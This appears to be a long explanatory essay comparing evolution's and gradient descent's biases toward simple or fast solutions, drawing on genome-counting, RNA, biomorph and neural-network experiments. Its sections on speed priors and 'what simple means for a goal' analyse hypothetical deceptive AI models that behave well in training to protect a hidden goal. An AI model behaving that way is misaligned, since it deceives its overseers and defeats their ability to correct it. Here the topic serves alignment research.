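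Limits on energy and resources may even explain some of the order that people attribute to the bottleneck. MRC CBU's *AI system self-organises to develop features of brains of complex organisms* (2023) describes an artificial network that Cambridge scientists trained under physical constraints like those on a brain, which needs energy and resources to grow and sustain its connections. The network developed some features of complex animals' brains as it learned its task. If physical constraints are enough to produce such features, finding those features in a real brain doesn't show that a small genome caused them.

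All these penalties act through selection, not through evolution's prior. The speed of neurons does rule out some circuits before selection acts. At five milliseconds a step, a computation with a million sequential steps takes 83 minutes, so no mutation could produce a mouse that finishes one while a hawk dives at it. But this is a hard limit on what a brain can do in a given time, not a gradual preference for fewer steps. Brains can also loop, so an animal with time to spare can keep thinking.

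### Why AI researchers care about speed priors

AI safety researchers are interested in speed priors mainly because they worry about deception. A deceptive AI model behaves well in training because it has worked out that doing so protects some other goal, which it intends to pursue later.

A simplicity prior may favor general planners with very simple goals. *Are minimal circuits deceptive?*, an earlier post by Hubinger, explains why such planners might be deceptive. Most simple goals differ from the one the designers intended, but a capable planner with almost any goal could see that behaving well in training will keep it in use, so it would score well anyway.

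Deception takes extra computation, however. A deceptive system has to check whether it is still in training, or work out again why it should behave well, while an honest one can go straight to the task. If training strongly favored fast programs, it might eliminate the deceptive ones.

How strongly it has to favor them depends on the charge. Suppose that deception adds 1% to a system's running time. Under Levin's measure that adds

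log₂ 1.01 ≈ 0.014 bits

so a deceptive system wins if its goal is even one bit shorter than the intended one. A steeper charge gives honesty more of an advantage, but a very steep one favors lookup tables, which have no goals and can't handle anything new. A useful speed prior would have to fall between these extremes. In *Musings on the Speed Prior*, Hubinger suggests that circuit size might avoid the need to choose, since gate count already combines speed with a kind of simplicity, but sees no particular reason to expect that the balance it strikes would be the right one.

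Memory weakens the argument further, because a system that can store its conclusions could work out just once that good behavior serves its goal, then look up that conclusion instead of deriving it again.

### When the fastest solution is to learn

The main objection in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* is that a fast program may itself have to learn. For instance, it might have to classify a picture using a set of labeled examples that changes every time. A lookup table could cover a few such problems, but it grows with each one, while a learning procedure stays the same size. If the table needs 1,000 gates per problem and the learning procedure needs 10 million in total, the learning procedure is smaller once there are more than 10,000 problems.

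The learner has to find a policy, meaning a way of choosing its answers, and then run it. Training rewards the learner for being fast overall. The quickest way to search is usually to accept the first policy that works, which will tend to be one that is easy to find rather than the fastest to run. Short policies are easy to find, so pressure for speed on the outer program can lead it to favor simple policies, and the worry about deception then applies again.

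Hubinger turns this into a proof. He assumes that the smallest circuit for some set of tasks is a learner of this kind, and that it finds a deceptive policy on one of them. He then combines the tasks into a single task that begins by choosing one of them at random. The same learner is still the smallest circuit that performs well enough on average, so the smallest circuit for the combined task sometimes behaves deceptively.

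As one reader noticed, the proof never uses the meaning of "deceptive", so it would work for any other property. It doesn't depend on the circuit being a learner either. It shows that a problem with a set of tasks is also a problem with one big task, and everything else depends on whether such a set exists.

Another reader doubted that it does, arguing that people use machine learning because they can't write down a good policy directly, whereas the fastest program could already contain the finished policy and skip the search. Hubinger replied that some families of problems have too many cases to prepare for. For instance, it is hard to imagine a faster way to find the lowest point of any bowl-shaped curve than a general method that moves downhill. The reader accepted that a giant lookup table would fail there, but still expected good ready-made rules of thumb to beat learning.

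A mouse's escape from a looming shadow is innate, so selection for quick reactions acts on it directly. In the many situations that no ancestor met, the mouse has to learn, and selection acts only on how well and how quickly it learns. How quickly it carries out the habits it learns depends on the biases of its learning.

### Weighing speed against simplicity

The forum post that proposed combining a charge for steps with a charge for description length takes a more hopeful view. It compares three simplified programs, each with the same planning routine:

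- An honest program stores a way to recognize the goal its trainers want, and pursues that goal.
- A fast deceptive program stores the same thing, along with a goal of its own and a test for whether training is over.
- A slow deceptive program stores only its own simple goal, and works out from scratch each time that it should serve the trainers' goal for now.

The fast deceptive program is slightly longer and slower than the honest one, so any combination of penalties on length and running time favors the honest program. The slow deceptive program may be shorter than the honest one, but it has to repeat its reasoning in every new situation. The honest program is still favored if the penalty for running that reasoning is larger than the penalty for the extra length needed to store the answer.

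Suppose the honest program is 1,000 bits longer than the slow deceptive one and takes a million steps. Levin's measure favors the honest program only if the deceptive one takes more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ times as long, which is longer than any physical computer could run. If the penalty were one bit per thousand steps, the honest program would be favored once the deceptive program's extra reasoning took more than a million steps. The hopeful conclusion therefore needs a time penalty far steeper than Levin's.

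Readers of the post questioned whether a trained network would contain a separate planning routine that could take any goal. They also doubted that the trainers' goal would take little space to store. The author conceded that the argument covers only deception, so a system could still openly pursue a goal that merely resembled the intended one during training. The comparison also leaves the objection about learning unresolved, because all three programs start with their planning routine. A program that had to find its own methods could pass the test for speed and still settle on a slow, simple and deceptive method.

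## Why random variation favors simple results in genomes and in neural networks

A search that accepts the first thing that works will often find something simple. This may be true of evolution too. More genomes tend to produce a given simple organism than a given complex one, so random mutation finds the simple one sooner and more often. This explanation doesn't depend on the genome being small.

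### Counting genomes

A hypothetical organism consists of a row of black and white tiles and has a genome of ten bits. Development reads the first three bits as a number from 0 to 7 and lays that many tiles. The next bits set the color of each tile in order, and any left over have no effect.

There are 1,024 genomes and 255 possible rows. Each row of seven tiles uses all ten bits, so only one genome produces it. Each row of one tile uses only four bits, and the other six can be anything, so 64 genomes produce it.

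| Tiles in the row | Different rows | Genomes for each row | Chance of each row | Chance of this length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 128 | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| 1 | 2 | 64 | 6.3% | 12.5% |
| 3 | 8 | 16 | 1.6% | 12.5% |
| 5 | 32 | 4 | 0.4% | 12.5% |
| 7 | 128 | 1 | 0.1% | 12.5% |

Each extra tile takes one more bit to describe and halves the chance of getting that row, as in a textbook simplicity prior. The genome has room for every row, so lack of space doesn't cause the bias. A longer genome wouldn't weaken it. With a five-bit number and room for 31 tiles, 128 times as many genomes would still produce an empty row as a row of seven tiles.

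The last column shows that a bias toward simple forms need not make the typical form simple. Any particular long row is unlikely, but there are more possible long rows than short ones. The two effects cancel here, so a random genome is as likely to produce seven tiles as none.

A simple organism also doesn't need a short genome. All 1,024 genomes are ten bits long, including those that produce an empty row. Random mutation favors rows that depend on few of those bits, but it doesn't remove the others. The genomic bottleneck limits the length of a brain's description, whereas this bias affects which brains are likely within that limit.

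### The coding theorem

Johnston, Dingle and colleagues (2022), in *Symmetry and simplicity spontaneously emerge from the algorithmic nature of evolution*, illustrate the general argument with monkeys typing at random. A monkey would have to hit 1,000 correct keys in a row to type "01" 500 times. If a computer ran the monkey's typing as a program, 21 correct characters would be enough to produce the same output.

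Levin's coding theorem makes this precise. The chance that a random program on a universal computer produces x is 2^(−K(x)), up to a constant factor. *A Geometric Coding Theorem* (2026) explains that a string produced by a huge number of long programs must also have a short one, so no string is common because of long programs alone.

Development isn't a universal computer, but part of the result holds for any fixed map from codes to outcomes. Rank the outcomes by how many codes produce them. If a share P(x) of all codes produces x, then at most 1/P(x) outcomes can be as common as x. Its rank is therefore no more than 1/P(x), and takes about log₂(1/P(x)) bits to write down. Anyone who knows the map can work out the ranking and use the rank to find x. So, up to small corrections,

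K(x) ≤ log₂(1/P(x)) + K(map)

A common outcome must therefore be simple, provided that the map is simple too.

Nobody can compute K exactly, so researchers test a practical version:

P(x) ≤ 2^(−aK(x) − b)

Here P(x) is the chance that a random code produces x, and K(x) is an estimate of x's description length, usually from a compression program. The constants a and b depend on the map but not on x. a corrects the scale of the estimate, and b shifts the limit up or down. In the tile example, if K is the number of tiles, then a is 1, b is 3, and P(x) equals the limit in every row.

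The bound is only an upper limit on probability, so simple outcomes can still be rare. A row of seven black tiles has a short description, but only one genome produces it, because this kind of development has no instruction for repeating a tile. Estimating K with a compression program can also overestimate complexity. A short program can generate the digits of pi, for example, but a compression program finds no pattern in them.

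### Proteins, RNA and yeast

Johnston and colleagues looked for this bias in nature. Many proteins work in complexes, which form when proteins stick together at particular patches on their surfaces. The researchers sorted 34,287 complexes from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive, into 120 arrangements, and measured each arrangement's complexity by how many kinds of patch it needs. Among complexes of six proteins, the most common arrangements needed few kinds of patch and were far more symmetric than the full set of possible arrangements.

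Selection may have made symmetric complexes common because they work better. To separate this effect from that of mutation, the researchers simulated square tiles that stick together according to rules in a genome. A population of 100 genomes evolved toward shapes of 16 tiles, and all 13,079,255 such shapes were equally fit. The 17 most symmetric shapes, just over a millionth of the total, made up about 30% of those that took over the population. How often a shape took over closely matched how often random genomes produced it.

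The pattern in the simulation also resembles that in real protein complexes, although Johnston and colleagues think the close agreement is probably partly luck. Mutation alone could therefore explain why protein complexes tend to be symmetric, but the simulation can't rule out that selection helped.

Agrawal, Bohlin and Louis (2026), in *How symmetry and complexity shape three-dimensional programmable self-assembly*, found an even stronger bias with cubes. Of the roughly 10¹⁴ shapes that 20 cubes can form, only one has every symmetry of a cube, yet about one in 30 of the random rule sets that reliably built a 20-cube shape produced it. Shapes are common because they need few kinds of cube, rather than because they are symmetric. A square of four cubes is as symmetric as a rod of four, but the square needs only one kind of cube and is the most common four-cube shape, while the rod needs three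 kinds and is the rarest.

The evidence from RNA is more direct. RNA is a chemical relative of DNA, and a strand of it folds when some of its bases pair up. A strand of 30 bases has about three million possible pairing patterns, but Johnston and colleagues found only 17,603 of them in a database of natural RNA, and simple patterns were much more common than complex ones. When they folded random sequences on a computer, the frequency of each pattern predicted its frequency in nature, with a correlation of 0.71. For strands of 100 bases, which they grouped into broader shapes, the correlation was 0.92.

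RNA strands of 126 bases have about 10¹² possible broad shapes, yet all 68 shapes in a database of natural RNA are among the 96 that random sequences produce most often (Martin, Camargo and Louis, 2024, *Bias in the arrival of variation can dominate over natural selection*). Selection still matters, because a random sequence with the right shape would probably do nothing useful.

In their third test, Johnston and colleagues ran a computer model of the yeast cell cycle with five million random settings of its 156 adjustable quantities and recorded how the level of one key molecule rose and fell. Simple curves were the most common, and the curve for normal yeast was among the simplest. This is weaker evidence because each quantity stayed between a quarter of its natural value and twice that value, which may have made the natural curve more likely to appear.

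### When a common form beats a fitter one

Martin and colleagues tested whether this bias can outweigh selection. They used biomorphs, branching stick figures that the biologist Richard Dawkins created for his book *The Blind Watchmaker* to show how powerful selection is. Eight genes determine the lines, and a ninth sets the number of growth rounds. Within the ranges the researchers allowed, there are 46,118,408 possible genomes, which produce nearly ten million distinguishable figures.

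A figure that stops growing early leaves some genes unused. Each of the eight line genes has seven possible values, so each unused gene multiplies the number of genomes for that figure by seven. The researchers' approximate formula gives these counts:

| Rounds of growth | Genomes for each figure |
|---|---|
| 2 | 33,614 |
| 3 | 686 |
| 4 | 14 |
| 5 or more | 2 |

Unused genes aren't the whole explanation, because simple figures still came from more genomes when the number of rounds was fixed at eight. Simple biomorphs also usually take fewer rounds to grow. The coding theorem includes no penalty for slow growth, because it is based on the number of codes, not their running time.

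To test whether the bias could outweigh selection, Martin and colleagues simulated a population of 500 that all had the same figure. Mutation could turn it into either of two fitter figures, and every other figure was fatal. Given the simulation's mutation rates, the fitter of the two would appear about once every 12,000 generations, and the other about once every 230. At every fitness advantage they tried, the one that arose more often usually took over first, because in most runs the fitter one hadn't appeared yet.

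This result depends on mutations being scarce. In a population of five million with the same mutation rate, the fitter figure would appear nearly every generation, and selection would probably favor it. The researchers also followed each population only until the first takeover.

### Starting from an ancestor

Evolution changes genomes that already work instead of drawing whole genomes at random. In another of Dawkins's examples, a monkey typing at random on 27 keys would need about 10⁴⁰ attempts to produce the 28 characters of "METHINKS IT IS LIKE A WEASEL". If selection keeps each letter once it is correct, about 756 keystrokes are enough.

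The same reasoning applies to the earlier comparison of designs with 10 and 1,010 functional sites. About 2²⁰⁰⁰ times as many genomes contain the shorter design, but if each site helps by itself, evolution doesn't have to find all 1,010 at once. The heavy penalty therefore applies only to the bits that must be in place before a change has any benefit.

For a lineage that already has a form x, the relevant question is how likely a mutation is to produce a new form y. Dingle, Hagolani and colleagues (2025), in *Bounding phenotype transition probabilities via conditional complexity*, tested this version of the bound:

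P(x → y) ≤ 2^(−aK(y | x) − b)

The conditional description length K(y | x) is small if the new form y is simple or similar to the old form x. Mutations can easily produce such forms, but they rarely produce one that is both complicated and very different from x. Complicated descendants of a complicated animal are therefore consistent with the bias.

The researchers tested the bound on five computer models, including one of daily rhythms and a detailed model of seal tooth growth. In most of them, changes that took more bits to describe were less likely, but the researchers often couldn't predict how quickly the probability would fall. The tooth model fitted the theory well. In experiments on real teeth, mutations also simplify teeth more often than they make them more complex. But teeth seem to have become more complex in most groups of mammals, so selection can overcome the bias.

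The review *Evolution as fitness landscape navigation* (2026) lists a bias toward simple forms among the properties shared by maps from genomes to organisms. But two of the five models showed no such bias when Dingle and colleagues drew genomes at random. One was a model of gene regulation that multiplies a 15-bit genome by a table of 225 random numbers. The table holds far more information than the genome, so K(map) is large and the bound allows complex outcomes to be common. The other was a simplified model of protein folding. Its shapes may have been too small to show the bias, or the compression program may have missed the relevant patterns. The shapes were also almost equally common, so there could be little bias of any kind.

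### Whether the bias extends to brains

The brain researchers Ocklenburg and Mundorf objected that asymmetry may be useful in nervous systems. In most people, for example, the left half of the brain does more language processing than the right. If asymmetry is useful, a bias toward symmetry might explain little about brains.

Johnston, Dingle and colleagues (2022), in *Reply to Ocklenburg and Mundorf*, agree that asymmetry can be useful, but point out that symmetry is only one kind of simplicity, since lungs and blood vessels follow simple branching rules without being symmetric. They leave open whether the bias shaped brains, but predict that early forms should be simpler than later ones and that random mutations should tend to simplify structures. The first prediction is a weak test, because any lineage that starts out simple has more room to become complex than to become simpler. The second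 is a better test, although mutations can also simplify a brain just by damaging it.

The biological evidence so far comes from molecules, simple shapes and computer models, not from real neural circuits. Johnston and colleagues also expect the bias toward simple results to be weak in traits that depend on many genes, because mutations can change such traits in many directions about equally easily. Many brain features are probably like this.

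Development could also be too complicated a map from genome to brain for the usual tests. The first inequality still holds if we take the egg and its chemistry as given, but then common brains only have to be simple relative to that machinery. A compression program is given only the wiring diagram, so it might rate a circuit as complex even though an egg could build it from a few instructions.

### The same argument for connection strengths

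Artificial networks are much easier to test, because researchers can set their connection strengths at random billions of times. The coding argument might also explain why large networks generalize well even though the Occam bound can't guarantee it.

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) proposed in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* that large networks generalize because random connection strengths tend to produce simple functions. A network's function is its answer to every possible input. The connection strengths correspond to the genome, and the function corresponds to the organism.

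Their test network had seven yes-or-no inputs, one yes-or-no output and about 2,000 parameters. Seven inputs have 128 combinations, so there are 2¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10³⁸, possible functions, and the network could represent almost all of them. Without training the network, the researchers sampled up to ten billion random sets of connection strengths and counted how often each function appeared. All the common functions were simple. The coding argument implies that if some functions are much more common than others, the common ones will be simple. The researchers needed the experiment because, as they acknowledge, the argument doesn't prove that a map has such a bias.

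To test whether this bias makes networks generalize, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) weakened it in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*. They drew the starting connection strengths of a ten-layer network from a bell curve. Increasing the curve's standard deviation from 1 to 8 made complex functions much more likely. They then trained both versions on 64 of the 128 input combinations until the networks made no mistakes, and tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit the training examples perfectly, so their performance on the other 64 depended on the networks' biases.

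When the correct function was simple, the networks with the weaker simplicity bias made far more mistakes on new inputs than those with the stronger bias. Both kinds of network did badly when the function was very complex. A learner with no bias did no better than chance. Averaged over all possible functions, all three learners would do equally badly, so a simplicity bias helps only if the problems a network is given tend to have simple solutions.

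Even the weaker bias made the simplest functions about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average function. Training the altered networks still usually produced a complex function, because the number of functions roughly doubles with each extra bit of complexity. In the original networks, the probability of each function fell fast enough with complexity to cancel this growth, as in the tile example.

Mingard and colleagues could largely predict the complexity of the trained networks' functions from how often untrained networks produced functions of each complexity and how well such functions could fit the data. This supports the view that the bias was the main cause, rather than some other effect of the starting strengths on training. A wider range of starting strengths also increased errors on handwritten digits and on the CIFAR-10 photographs, although those networks were too large to check in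 the same way.

Mingard and colleagues also compared the bias with a strict limit on complexity, which resembles a genomic bottleneck. They discarded every function above a chosen complexity and gradually raised the limit. The unbiased learner did best when the limit equaled the complexity of the correct function, and made steadily more mistakes as the limit rose further. The performance of the strongly biased networks hardly changed, because they seldom produced very complex functions. A small genome would therefore do little to make brains simpler if development has a similarly strong bias, but would matter much more if the bias is weak.

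## How evolution's bias compares with that of gradient descent

A newborn has to grow its brain from an inherited genome, whereas a copy of a trained language model has every connection strength exactly as training left it. What the model learned never has to fit into a short code, so a genomic bottleneck can't explain any bias gradient descent has toward simple solutions.

Any comparison depends on whether training corresponds to evolution or to one animal's life. If it corresponds to evolution, the model's parameters correspond to the genome. People who compare evolution with gradient descent usually treat the parameters this way. If training corresponds to one animal's life, the parameters correspond to synapses, and the genome corresponds to the program that engineers write to set up and train the network. That program can be very short. Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal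 LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, point out that before training, a network's design and one random seed specify it completely.

### Storage

Kimi K3.1 Pro, a language model whose parameters anyone can download, has 2.8 trillion of them, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page. Its predecessor is the same size and stores its weights, which make up nearly all the parameters, at 4 bits each, according to the model description *Kimi K3*. At that precision, the newer model takes up

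2.8 × 10¹² × 4 ≈ 1.1 × 10¹³ bits

The conserved part of the human genome can hold about 490 million bits, so the model has room for about 23,000 times as much.

| | Bits | Multiple of the conserved genome |
|---|---|---|
| Conserved part of the human genome | 4.9 × 10⁸ | 1 |
| Whole human genome | 6 × 10⁹ | 12 |
| Language model with 2.8 trillion 4-bit parameters | 1.1 × 10¹³ | 23,000 |
| List of a human brain's synapses | 3.7 × 10¹⁵ | 7.6 million |

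Language models also face a bottleneck, though a mild one compared with the genome's, because their training text contains more information than their parameters can hold. The Kimi Team's *Kimi K2* (2025) describes an earlier model with a trillion parameters that trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The models that Finzi and colleagues studied need about 2.9 bits to encode each token. At that rate, the text comes to about 45 trillion bits, but a trillion 4-bit parameters can hold only 4 trillion, so the model has to leave out about nine tenths of the information in its training text.

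### How information gets in

Gradient descent adjusts every parameter after each batch of text. Natural selection works only through the number of offspring, which isn't enough to identify which gene helped.

Even so, a token of text and a human life add surprisingly similar amounts. Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026), in *Requential Coding*, compressed language models to about one bit per parameter. Those models had trained on 20 tokens per parameter, roughly the ratio that gives the lowest error for a given amount of computation. On average, then, each token added at most

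1/20 = 0.05 bits

For humans, the upper limit that Hledík and colleagues derived is 600 bits per generation in a population of 10,000, or 0.06 bits per life. A human life takes decades, while a large training run processes trillions of tokens in a few months.

Gradient descent also has no counterpart to the minimum benefit, about 5 × 10⁻⁵ in a population of 10,000, that a functional site needs to withstand drift. Take a book of 130,000 tokens, which at 2.9 bits per token contains about 380,000 bits. An animal would need 190,000 sites to inherit it, and for all of them to withstand drift, knowing the book would have to raise fitness by

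190,000 × 5 × 10⁻⁵ = 9.5

or 950%. A language model can memorize a book that hardly matters to its overall performance, if the training text repeats the book often enough.

### What running time costs

Kimi K3 sends every token through 93 layers and uses 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters, so an easy token takes about as much computation as a hard one. A method that finishes in the early layers saves no computation, so training doesn't favor it for being short. But a method that needs more sequential steps than the layers provide is impossible. This limit is close to the roughly one hundred steps a brain can take in half a second.

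The model uses only 4% of its parameters for any one token. It has plentiful memory and takes few sequential steps, and by Hubinger's argument about brains, this combination should favor fast algorithms.

A language model can get around the limit by writing out its reasoning, because every token it writes allows another pass through all the layers. Its running time then varies from answer to answer. Reinforcement learning rewards good answers, and developers can also subtract from the reward for length. Suppose that a correct answer earns one point and every thousand tokens of reasoning subtract 0.01. Cutting the reasoning from 20,000 tokens to 10,000 then gains 0.1 points, which is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of a correct answer by less than ten percentage points. This penalty is far steeper than Levin's, and like an animal's energy use, it works through selection. Without such a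 penalty, training does not directly favor short reasoning.

### Whether trained networks are compressible

A network with billions of parameters may still have learned something with a short description. There is some reason to expect this, because random connection strengths tend to produce simple functions, but the direct evidence comes from compressing trained networks.

Much of this work aims at a guarantee like the Occam bound, but one that uses the length of the compressed network instead of the parameter count. Researchers call a guarantee "vacuous" if even random guessing would satisfy it. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023) provided the first non-vacuous guarantees for language models, including models with over 800 million parameters. It treated each document as one example, which left so few examples per parameter that the method had to compress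 the networks more than 100-fold. According to Finzi and colleagues, this severely hurt the networks' performance.

Finzi and colleagues counted single tokens instead. For a network with N parameters of b bits each, trained on D tokens from a vocabulary of V, they proved that with high probability

error on new tokens ≤ training error + C ln V + Σ√C + √(2C) + rounding loss

C ≈ (N/D) × b × ln 2

Here Σ measures how much the error varies from token to token, and the rounding loss is the accuracy lost by storing each parameter in only b bits. The √(2C) term accounts for rare tokens to which the network assigns a probability close to zero.

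In a typical case with 3 bits per parameter, 20 tokens per parameter and a vocabulary of 50,000, the terms after the training error add up to about 1.8 nats (a nat is 1.44 bits). The training error is about 2 nats, so the network gives the correct token a typical probability of 14%. The guarantee of 3.8 nats corresponds to 2%, and random guessing to 0.002%. The guarantee is therefore loose but still much better than random guessing. It covers only new tokens that follow the passages in the training text, not new kinds of text.

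Finzi and colleagues used prequential coding to test whether large networks learn simpler things than their size allows, which a fixed number of bits per parameter can't show. A sender and a receiver start with identical untrained networks. The sender transmits the training text one token at a time, using the network's current predictions to shorten the message, and both networks train on each token as it arrives. At the end, the receiver has both the text and the trained network. The total length of the message, minus the length needed to send the text using the finished network, is an estimate of the information in the network. This estimate grew roughly with the square root of the number of parameters, so a network 100 times larger, trained on 100 times as much text, held only about ten times as much information.

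Qiu and colleagues object that this subtraction doesn't yield a code from which the network could be rebuilt, and they offer a method that does. A "student" network generates candidate texts for its own training, and a more advanced "teacher" network selects one. The code records only which candidate the teacher selected, which takes few bits when the two networks nearly agree. Among networks with equal performance, the larger ones had shorter codes, even as the number of parameters grew 100-fold, so parameter count, like genome length, is evidently a poor guide to information content.

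These short codes depend on a lot of computation by the decoder, which needs about as much to rebuild the student as it took to train it. An embryo likewise has to do a lot of work to turn a genome into a brain. The method compresses the student rather than the teacher, although the student performs nearly as well.

Image classifiers show a similar pattern. In *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) applied the prequential estimate to networks trained on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a version with 100 categories. Networks that contained more information generalized worse, with correlations above 0.9.

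Gradient descent can thus find compressible solutions without a genomic bottleneck, though Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements don't explain why. A compressible solution can still contain far more information than a genome. At one bit per parameter, Kimi K3.1 Pro would hold about 5,700 times as much as the conserved genome can. The true multiple is probably lower, because the number of bits per parameter fell as models grew.

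### Learning as a search over programs

Bushnaq (2025), in *From SLT to AIT*, offers a possible explanation. It begins with an ideal learner that gives equal initial weight to every program of one fixed length. Many more of these programs contain a given simple rule than a given complicated one, for the same reason that more of the ten-bit genomes produced each short row of tiles. Bushnaq then stops every program that exceeds a set time or memory limit, and a similar result holds for rules that stay within the limits.

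In a network, parameter settings take the place of programs. Let w be a setting that predicts well, and let P be the share of all settings whose predictions match those of w to within ε bits on every possible input. Over n predictions, the total error of an ideal Bayesian learner is at most

error of w + log₂(1/P) + nε

If one setting in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ matches w and ε is 0.001, then over a million predictions the learner does at most 2,000 bits worse than w, or 0.002 bits per prediction.

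Unlike the Occam bound, this bound doesn't require future examples to resemble past ones. Bushnaq gives the example of a classifier that learns from pictures of animals outdoors and then has to recognize animals indoors. The guarantee is useful only if some w works in both places and enough settings match it. It also assumes the learner keeps learning from its mistakes, most of which could come right after the move indoors.

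This result doesn't show that gradient descent prefers short programs. It is about ideal Bayesian learning, and gradient descent may behave differently. The proof also doesn't show that the settings most common in a network correspond to short programs. Bushnaq's earlier sketch, *Proof idea*, described learning in some networks as equivalent to a search over programs with limited length, running time and memory. The later essay describes this as probably false for networks in general, because its definition of a network includes a family of polynomials, which can't run programs. Bushnaq tried to prove the claim for transformers, the networks used in language models, when they write out their reasoning. The difficulty was stopping unused parameters from interfering with the computation. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) also describes a gap between the theory of shortest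 programs and the measures of description length that engineers use for networks.

Running time matters in Bushnaq's theory only as a cutoff. A program that finishes with time to spare has no advantage over one that barely finishes, so even if the theory is right, it doesn't imply that networks have a speed prior.

### Memorization and shortcuts

Networks can also learn things that aren't simple. Qiu and colleagues trained a language model repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens. Its training error kept falling, but its code kept growing, and the guarantee was strongest after about one pass through the text. After that, the model increasingly memorized the text.

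Training error alone can't distinguish memorization from understanding. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, note that one network can reach a given error by memorizing examples, which takes up a large share of its weights, while another reaches the same error with a general rule that takes up few. Their measure of complexity, λ, depends on how quickly the share of suitable parameter settings shrinks as the required accuracy rises. With n examples, describing the network takes roughly

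λ log₂ n

bits. If λ is 100 and there are a million examples, that is about 2,000 bits. In language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, higher values of λ tended to go with networks that were harder to compress. The measure could help to detect memorization, but it doesn't show that training avoids it.

Shortcuts are a different problem, because a rule like "sand means camel" can be simpler than the correct one. Suppose that it works for 95% of the training pictures and takes 100 bits, while a rule based on the animals' shapes takes 10,000 bits but is always right. According to the minimum description length principle, which Yang and colleagues describe as a formal version of Occam's razor, the best model is the one that minimizes the length of the rule plus the length of the corrections it needs. Recording which pictures break the sand rule takes about 0.286 bits per picture. With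 n pictures, the shape rule gives the shorter total when

10,000 < 100 + 0.286n

which happens at about 34,600 pictures. With fewer pictures, a preference for short descriptions favors the wrong rule. If every camel in the training set stands on sand, the shortcut wins however many pictures there are.

A large network can learn the rule that sand means camel and memorize the exceptions, so it can score perfectly in training and still fail on a new camel in a meadow. A genome is too small to hold the list of exceptions, but it can easily hold the shortcut. Goslings that follow a person instead of their mother are relying on an inherited shortcut of this kind.

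### Evolving networks that learn

Evolution and learning also affect each other, because animals that learn well leave more offspring. Midler and Vazquez (2026), in *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*, a study they first posted in 2025, combined the two without the Lamarckian step that Shuvaev and colleagues used. Each generation went as follows:

1. Every network in the population starts with a slightly altered copy of a parent's starting weights.
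2. Each network trains briefly by gradient descent, and the researchers score the result.
3. The researchers pick parents from the three best networks, discard what those networks learned, and pass on the weights they started with.

In the main experiment, the networks had to learn which attributes belong to which items, for example that a canary can fly and sing. Evolution ran for 4,000 generations, with 100 passes through the data in each. The networks' errors at birth stayed level or rose over the generations, but the evolved networks learned much faster, reaching the target in 148 passes, compared with 1,597 for networks that hadn't evolved.

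With 100 networks per generation, evolution used 40 million passes to save 1,449 per network, so it would save as many passes as it used only after about 27,600 networks had learned the task. That makes it inefficient for an engineer who needs one network, but a species has new learners in every generation, so the savings can add up.

The evolved networks also learned in a different order. Ordinary networks first learn to distinguish broad categories, such as plants and animals, and then narrower ones, such as birds and fish. Networks from late in evolution learned the broad and narrow distinctions at the same time. Learning broad distinctions first is a kind of simplicity bias, so evolution seems to have weakened that bias in this experiment.

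A second experiment, on balancing a pole, had a less clear result. The evolved networks kept the pole up for about 5 of a possible 1,000 steps, no better than untrained networks, although their movements partly matched those of successful networks.

The journal eLife called the evidence incomplete. One reviewer wanted a control in which networks trained briefly, received random changes and then continued without selection. Another suspected that evolution had merely pushed the network's internal responses to different items further apart, which would make almost any sorting of the items easier to learn. This reviewer also pointed out that similar methods already existed. The main limitation for a comparison with real genomes is that each network inherited all its starting weights, so the experiment had no bottleneck and can't show how a small genome affects learning.

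### Which bias is stronger

In online discussions, some people argue that training has a much stronger simplicity bias than the evolutionary process that shaped our innate drives. Others conclude the opposite from the small size of the genome. Both can be right, because evolution can have a tight limit on total genome length while training applies a larger penalty to each added bit of complexity.

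Evolution clearly has the tighter limit. To compare the penalty per bit, suppose two designs work equally well but one takes 20 more bits. A textbook simplicity prior favors the shorter one by a million to one. In the small networks that Mingard and colleagues studied, the probability of a function fell about that steeply as its complexity rose. Selection against maintaining the 20 extra bits favors the shorter design by less than 1%. Mutation can favor it by as much as the textbook prior does, but only if all 20 bits must be in place before any of them helps.

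Among solutions that fit within the limit, gradient descent may therefore have a stronger bias toward simplicity than evolution does. This is a guess, because nobody has measured the penalty for each extra bit in a large language model or in a brain.

### What "simple" means for a goal

The strength of the bias matters for the worry that training might favor deceptive systems because they can have very simple goals. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith complains that such arguments are often too vague about what "simplicity" means and how training selects for it.

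A network's method might be called simple if it could be written as a short program, though the program's length depends on the programming language, or if the network uses few parameters for it. Some writers also call an outcome simple just because it was likely to begin with. "The murderer is a man" is more probable than "the murderer is a man with brown hair and a dog", but that doesn't show that the murderer is simple. If "simple" means "likely", then the claim that training favors simple outcomes is true by definition and predicts nothing.

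Carlsmith suspects that the coding theorem has this flaw, since it seems to apply to any map from parameters to functions. The experiments are more convincing because they measure simplicity separately, with an ordinary compression program.

Carlsmith also estimates how many parameters a simpler goal would save. Suppose that a model with a trillion parameters uses 1% of them to represent 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty. Each concept then takes a million parameters, or a millionth of the model. But the model needs the concept of honesty anyway to understand what people say, so a goal of being honest only has to point to it. Pointing to one of 2⁵⁰ concepts takes 50 bits. At one parameter per bit, a simpler goal could save at most 50 parameters, or one twenty-billionth of the model.

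Whether a 50-bit saving is negligible depends on why simplicity matters. If a simpler goal helps only by freeing parameters for other work, Carlsmith is right that the saving is tiny. Under a textbook simplicity prior, the size of the rest of the model doesn't matter, and saving 50 bits would favor the simpler goal by 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, to one. Selection against the upkeep of 50 bits in a human genome would favor the simpler goal by about 1%. Anyone who argues that training will select the simplest goal has to specify which of these cases applies.

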